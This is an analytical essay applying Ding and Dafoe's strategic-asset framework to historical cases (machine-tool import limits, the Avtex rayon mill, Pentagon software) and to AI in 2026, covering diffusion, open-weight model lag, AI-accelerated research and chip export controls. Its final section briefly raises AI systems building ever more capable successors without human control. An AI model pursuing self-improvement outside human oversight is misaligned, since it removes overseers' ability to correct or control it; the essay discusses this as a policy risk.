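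Machine tools, which cut and shape metal, are Ding and Dafoe's example of an asset wrongly called strategic. In March 1983 the industry's trade association asked the government to restrict imports of eighteen types of tool on national security grounds. Dinopoulos and Kreinin (1991), in *The U.S. VER on Machine Tools*, found the industry an unlikely one to win protection because it had only 77,600 employees, spread over more than a thousand firms, and paid above-average wages. They considered the usual explanations for protection, such as concentrated lobbying and the number of votes at stake, and concluded that only two fit: American firms were losing ground to foreign competitors, and the government had considered machine tools essential to defense since the 1940s.

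In May 1986 President Reagan decided to seek limits on machine tool imports. A White House (1986) statement called the industry "a small yet vital component of the U.S. defense base". The directive behind it, the White House's *Machine Tools and National Security* (1986), set separate targets by product and country. Japan's share of the American market for computer-controlled lathes, for example, was to return to its 1981 level. In December a further White House (1986) statement announced that Japan and Taiwan had accepted limits for five years. West Germany and Switzerland had not agreed to limits, so the administration gave them maximum import levels and threatened to act alone if they exceeded them.

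Ding and Dafoe think officials were wrong to treat the whole machine-tool sector as strategic. But according to Dinopoulos and Kreinin, whom they cite, officials picked out seven of the eighteen types, about half of machine-tool imports, on national security grounds. They may not have chosen very well, since the seven included lathes without computer control. The restricted machines that Taiwan sold to America in 1987 cost about $10,000 each on average, compared with $87,000 for Japan's, which suggests that not all of them were rare technology.

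Dinopoulos and Kreinin estimated that the restraints accounted for 17 percent of the price of an American machine tool in 1987 but none of it in 1988, and that they transferred about $100 million to foreign producers. The economist Kala Krishna, in a comment printed with their paper, thought their price model was too crude for the transfer estimate to be taken very seriously. Japanese firms also added 21 plants in the United States between 1986 and 1988, partly to get around the limits. This gave America more of the domestic capacity it wanted, but under foreign ownership. In December 1991 the White House (1991) sought a limited extension that would phase out the limits on computer-controlled machines over two years. The restraints' stated purpose was to make the country safer, and none of these figures measures whether they did.

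### A rayon mill that the Pentagon had overlooked

Avtex Fibers, of Front Royal, Virginia, made rayon for the clothing industry. In early November 1988 it shut down, blaming foreign competition, and put 1,300 people out of work. The Defense Department and NASA then discovered that they needed Avtex, because it was the only producer of a rayon yarn that protected rocket nozzles from the heat of burning fuel.

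The Los Angeles Times' *Avtex Defense Supply Firm Stops Operations* reported that there was enough yarn to make the Standard missile until February, the submarine-launched Trident D-5 until the middle of 1989 and the space shuttle's boosters until the end of that year. Industry experts thought that an acrylic yarn would work at least as well, but testing it would take two years or more, longer than these stocks would last.

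The plant reopened after a week. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Avtex, Maker of Fiber for Shuttle, to Reopen Plant*, aerospace companies had signed long-term contracts with encouragement from NASA and the Defense Department. Material for the boosters was only about 5 percent of the plant's output.

Ding and Dafoe saw this as a dependency that officials had missed. An assessment of the whole rayon industry would probably have found nothing strategic about it, and the firm's prospects depended mainly on the market for clothes. The quick rescue complicates the example, however. The rocket makers had good reason to keep their supplier in business and paid to do so once they knew it was failing, but they had lacked warning. If a few private contracts can solve a problem within a week, the state may need to do little more than keep track of suppliers.

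The rescue did not last either. The Roanoke Times' *Avtex Seeks Bankruptcy Protection* reported that the plant shut in the autumn of 1989, after Virginia's water board revoked its permit to discharge waste. The Department of Justice's *U.S., FMC Settle Avtex Fibers Superfund Lawsuit in Virginia* (1999) put the number of environmental violations at more than 2,000. Officials watching only for foreign competition would have missed this environmental risk.

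### Four hundred programming languages

Ding and Dafoe think officials overlooked software as infrastructure. Pentagon projects had come to use some 400 programming languages, because each project tended to choose whatever suited its own equipment. This largely made work harder for people outside the project. Programmers had to retrain when they moved between projects, and they could seldom reuse code or tools written for a different system. To reduce the confusion, the Pentagon sponsored a common language, Ada.

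The Ada program suggests that officials understood the Pentagon's internal software problem fairly well. They had more trouble connecting military software to the commercial industry. The Office of Technology Assessment found that government rules had helped create separate defense and commercial software businesses, which often did not share technology. The military usually ordered custom-built systems to rigid requirements, while commercial customers used as much ready-made software as they could. The Pentagon also claimed rights to technical data so that other firms could bid for later contracts, which made software companies fear that it would hand their work to competitors.

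The separation limited how much each side benefited from the other, so the infrastructure logic fits. But the same assessment described the American software industry as strong and competitive. Neglecting software as infrastructure may have hurt the military a good deal without doing much harm to the industry's global position.

### How much can these cases prove?

Ding and Dafoe used their own framework to decide which judgments were mistakes, so the mistakes cannot confirm the framework. Someone who thinks that military significance alone makes an asset strategic could read the same documents and count the machine-tool restraints as a success. Ding and Dafoe reply that their theory is diagnostic and that the case study illustrates how to use it. They acknowledge that the framework "cannot resolve debates about strategic assets" and offer it as a shared vocabulary for those debates. This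 defense is reasonable, although a shared vocabulary can make an argument clearer without making its conclusion correct.

The cases also differ in how much they depend on the framework. Anyone could see that the rocket makers were going to run out of yarn without considering externalities, but no comparable event showed that machine tools were safe to leave to the market. A proper test would have people score a range of assets in advance, then check years later which ones had run short or which industries had been impossible to rebuild.

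Such a test would need a scale, and the three factors have none. Because the factors are multiplied, two assessors can agree on which asset is higher on every factor and still disagree about which is more strategic. Suppose a second assessor ranks the two invented assets above in the same order on every factor, but gives Asset B 0.4 each time instead of 0.5. Asset B's product falls from 0.125 to 0.064, which is below Asset A's 0.081. There is also no score above which an asset deserves a president's time.

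It is also unclear how large an "asset" should be, and an assessor who always worked at one level would miss something. Machine tools as a group look too broad, but Dinopoulos and Kreinin mention a Toshiba sale of sophisticated machines that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. In the Avtex case, officials needed to look at a single yarn. With software, they needed to look across hundreds of projects, because one project's choice of programming language is trivial and the cost appears only in the aggregate.

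Computer chips are a harder test because Ding and Dafoe think they show all three logics. Irwin and Klenow found evidence that production know-how crossed borders, which weakens the cumulative case for favoring American chipmakers. The case still has some force because firms learned most from their own output.

The infrastructure case is different because it rests on benefits to the people who use chips. Better chips improve computers, telephones and weapons, and the chipmaker cannot charge for all of that improvement. Evidence about what chipmakers learn from one another does not count against this. But an American computer maker can get the same improvement from a Japanese chip if Japan sells it at a similar price, so the rivalry factor may be small even if the externality is large. Benefits to users are a reason to make chips at home only if domestic users learn something from having the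 factory nearby, or if a foreign supplier might hold back its best chips. The second possibility is the dependency logic, and its strength depends on who the supplier is and how many others there are.

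## Is AI strategic by Ding and Dafoe's test?

*The Logic of Strategic Assets* ends by applying the test to artificial intelligence. It concluded in 2021 that all three logics apply to AI, that the infrastructure logic matters most, and that the dependency logic had drawn "a disproportionate share of the attention".

Ding and Dafoe put infrastructure first because they regard AI as a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, such a technology spreads through most of the economy and raises productivity as other inventions and practices adapt to it. Electric power spread through manufacturing only after engineers had developed the steam turbine, about ten years after the dynamo. If AI follows the same pattern, its effective spread will take decades, and private investors will find it hard to capture most of the gains. They cite a study of six earlier general-purpose technologies, which found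 that speeding up their commercial development had required large, sustained government investment. They expected armed forces to face a similar problem, since the Pentagon still kept its AI projects apart from civilian software practice, as it had with the programming language Ada.

Ding and Dafoe saw the cumulative logic mainly in online platforms such as Facebook and Amazon, where more users supply more data, the data improve the models, and better models attract more users. They thought it would vary across military uses. An army that builds on open civilian research, for example to recognize objects in reconnaissance images, will find it hard to keep a lead, while one that has to fit AI into a complex weapon may keep its lead for longer.

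In his July 2021 summary of *The Logic of Strategic Assets* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Connor Wright counted AI as a strategic good but wrote that "AI is not as strategic as you may think" and that "there are no high barrier entries to AI". Ding and Dafoe made neither claim. They never scored AI on their formula, and they expected low barriers only in some military uses. They criticized people who called AI strategic for paying too much attention to one of the reasons.

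### Export controls on chip-making machines

That complaint was partly about the machines that make chips. In 2019 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, recommended that the United States keep using export controls to protect its lead in this equipment. American firms had about half of the world market, so a ban could hold back China's chipmakers and, through them, its AI and weapons.

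But toolmaking also has a cumulative side, for which the best policy is to sell as much as possible everywhere. Suppose that an American and a Japanese toolmaker each sell 100 machines a year, and that 30 of the American firm's machines go to China. If Washington bans those sales and the Japanese firm takes them over, the Japanese firm will make 130 machines a year and the American firm 70. The Japanese firm will then gain experience almost twice as fast and have more revenue to spend on research.

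The United States can ask its allies to impose the same ban, but then Chinese toolmakers gain the customers. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that heavy reliance on export controls encourages rival supply chains. It puts China's state investment fund for chips at close to $100 billion. Ding and Dafoe's framework explains why the policy has a drawback, but offers no way to compare a few years' delay for China with a smaller market share for American toolmakers.

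### Who is under-investing?

Four years after the launch of ChatGPT, a quarter of American business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms, while growth in adoption has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. Overall adoption has been slightly higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

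The survey counts any use of AI in any part of a business, however light. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. They thought its effect on national productivity was small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth had mostly begun before the current AI systems arrived. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, saw signs of an effect in November but called them "debatable and not large".

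All this fits the forecast of slow diffusion, but four years of data are not enough to tell whether AI will take ten years to spread or forty. There is also a reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Carollo and colleagues note that AI already speeds up research and programming, so it may help produce the complementary inventions it needs, whereas a dynamo could not help design a steam turbine.

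The infrastructure logic requires both slow diffusion and private investors who spend too little because others get much of the benefit. It is hard to believe that investors are spending too little on data centers for this reason. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that five large technology companies raised their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. He projects that spending on the American buildout will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share than the railroad boom took, and railroads are Ding and Dafoe's standard example of infrastructure.

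In principle, even this could be too little if the benefits to everyone else were larger still. It could also be too much, because part of what each company hopes to earn will come from customers it takes from the others, which is no gain to the country. If they all build for the same customers, they could all lose money, like the two aircraft makers in Krugman's example.

Businesses are more likely to under-invest in the skills and reorganization they need to get much use out of AI. A company that trains its staff to work with AI loses some of the benefit when they leave, just as chipmakers did when their engineers changed jobs. A hospital that learns by costly trial and error how to reorganize its billing around AI cannot charge the hospitals that copy it.

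There is little direct evidence of this. Furman calculates that private investment outside data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. The boom may be drawing money away from other uses, partly by keeping interest rates higher. But national accounts do not count staff training as investment, so the figures cannot show whether businesses are neglecting it.

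Ding developed this side of the argument after 2021. Testifying to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, distinguished a country's capacity to make breakthroughs from its capacity to spread them through the economy. He thought the second was often a better guide to long-term growth. To compare the two, he sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into two groups. The quality of a country's top universities, for example, went under innovation, and links between universities and businesses went under diffusion. A lower number is a better rank:

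| Average world rank | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Innovation capacity** | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| **Diffusion capacity** | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China almost matched the United States in innovation but was far behind in diffusion. Ding compared China with the Soviet Union, which outsiders had overestimated because of its scientific strength. He recommended that the United States support both community colleges that train AI workers and advisory services that help small businesses adopt AI.

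The rankings predate ChatGPT, and the result depends on how Ding sorted the indicators. In the same testimony, he repeated a claim from an article he had co-written that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. That claim has not held up, but a narrower gap makes diffusion more important, because if two countries have models of similar quality, the one that uses them better will gain more. The rivalry factor is also probably higher for using AI than for inventing it, because skilled workers and reorganized firms mostly stay where they are, unlike the production know-how that spread easily between American and Japanese chipmakers.

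### A three-month lead

If the cumulative logic were strong, the leading AI companies would be hard to catch. One simple check is how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had reached the same score as an open-weight model on a combined set of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

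The lag also has not grown among the leading Chinese releases. Raschka found that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but those that can have been catching up within months. This is good evidence against a strong cumulative logic. The main reservation, which Raschka raises himself, is that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

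The cumulative logic could still become stronger if AI speeds up AI research, because the company with the best model would then improve fastest. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Its estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

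Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Goldberg and her colleagues had warned that chip firms can choose to withhold what they know, and Anthropic did the same.

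OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published figures in November on how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that prediction errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. AI assistance is one possible cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggested a more ordinary one, namely that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, when it finally succeeded, gained the benefit of two years of human research at once. An improvement of that kind would not keep compounding. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which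 models learn to solve problems and write code.

Even if AI does speed up research, the leader's lead in time doesn't necessarily grow. Suppose a follower is three months behind, and any company with a model as good as the leader's current one can do research twice as fast. The leader speeds up immediately, and the follower reaches that level three months later. By then the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in six months. Both now work at double speed, so the follower is still three months behind, although the gap in ability has doubled.

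Raschka's short lags are therefore compatible with a growing gap in what the models can do. That gap may hardly matter to a business that takes years to adopt AI, but it could matter a great deal in cyberattack and defense. The lead in time would grow only if something stopped the follower from using AI in research as the leader does, such as the leader keeping its best models private or the follower not having enough computing power.

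### Chips, models and rare earths

American export controls aim to cause a shortage of computing power in China. CNAS points out that chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, so governments can control them more easily than ideas. The United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China from 2019 and of advanced AI chips from 2022. In his 2023 testimony, Ding described China's own chip industry as several generations behind the leading edge. He and his co-authors had found 17 Chinese language models that used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three that used Chinese-made chips.

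In July 2025, CNAS expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen as the controls took effect. The gap has instead narrowed according to Raschka's figures, at least for models the public can use. Smugglers have supplied China with some restricted chips. Better methods also compensate for scarce hardware, and CNAS cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. The shortage may hurt China more when millions of businesses want to run AI at the same time. If so, it would slow the diffusion of AI more than invention.

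Exploiting a rival's dependence can also lead the rival to end it. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales to China of the H20, a less powerful AI chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay critical of American policy, Chinese officials promptly told developers not to buy the chip, and a regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. In October China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, which American industry needs. The American boom also relies on foreign factories. Furman assumes that imports make up close to 90 percent of spending on computers for data centers.

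Governments can cut off access to models as well as chips. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers who relied on them had to switch to other models or wait until July 1, when the two models returned.

Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic excludes anything a state does not need to keep buying, such as nuclear weapons. A downloaded AI model therefore creates little dependence, because a government can stop a company from releasing its next model but cannot recall the copies people already have. A model that runs only on its maker's computers can create a lot of dependence, unless a rival offers one that is nearly as good. Chips fall in between, because they work for years but a growing industry always needs more.

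The same distinction helps with the analogy in Russell and McGravey's *Digital oil* (2025). They think oil is a better guide to policy on chips and AI than the more common comparison with nuclear technology, partly because private companies develop them and people use them widely. Their recommendations include international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips. Ding and Dafoe also treat oil as the classic strategic asset, because all three logics apply to it.

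The analogy to oil suits computing power better than models. Oil is hard to stockpile because countries burn so much of it, and when the United States stopped selling to Japan in 1941, it cut off 80 percent of Japan's supply. A chip embargo, by contrast, slows the growth of China's computing power but leaves its existing data centers running. Oil also can't be copied, as a model can. As of the end of 2026, the case for calling AI strategic is strongest for the advanced chips that few firms can make and for the skills needed to use AI well. It is weaker for models, because others can match them within months.

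### Harms that every country shares

The formula is little help in assessing some of the most serious things AI might do. Kaplan wrote that, given the uncertainty over whether AI systems will behave as people intend, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He meant AI systems that develop ever more capable successors without people in control. Suppose one company's haste increased the chance of an accident that would hurt every country equally. The harm would be important, and the company would bear only a small part of it, so both of those factors would be high. But the rivalry factor would be zero because no nation would gain on another, and that would make the product zero.

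Ding and Dafoe know that their test works this way, and give ozone as an example. They add in a footnote that governments may still have good reason to attend to such assets because of their absolute benefits. They are thinking of assets like basic medical research, but the same reasoning applies to a shared danger.

A shared danger requires a different kind of policy. A country that slows down its own AI companies bears the whole burden, while most of the safety benefit goes to others. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for the others to act, and an agreement between them could achieve more than any could alone. The same technology can also be strategic in one respect and a shared danger in another. A subsidy that extends a country's lead might then increase the risk to everyone, including that country, and a single strategic score for AI would not show this.
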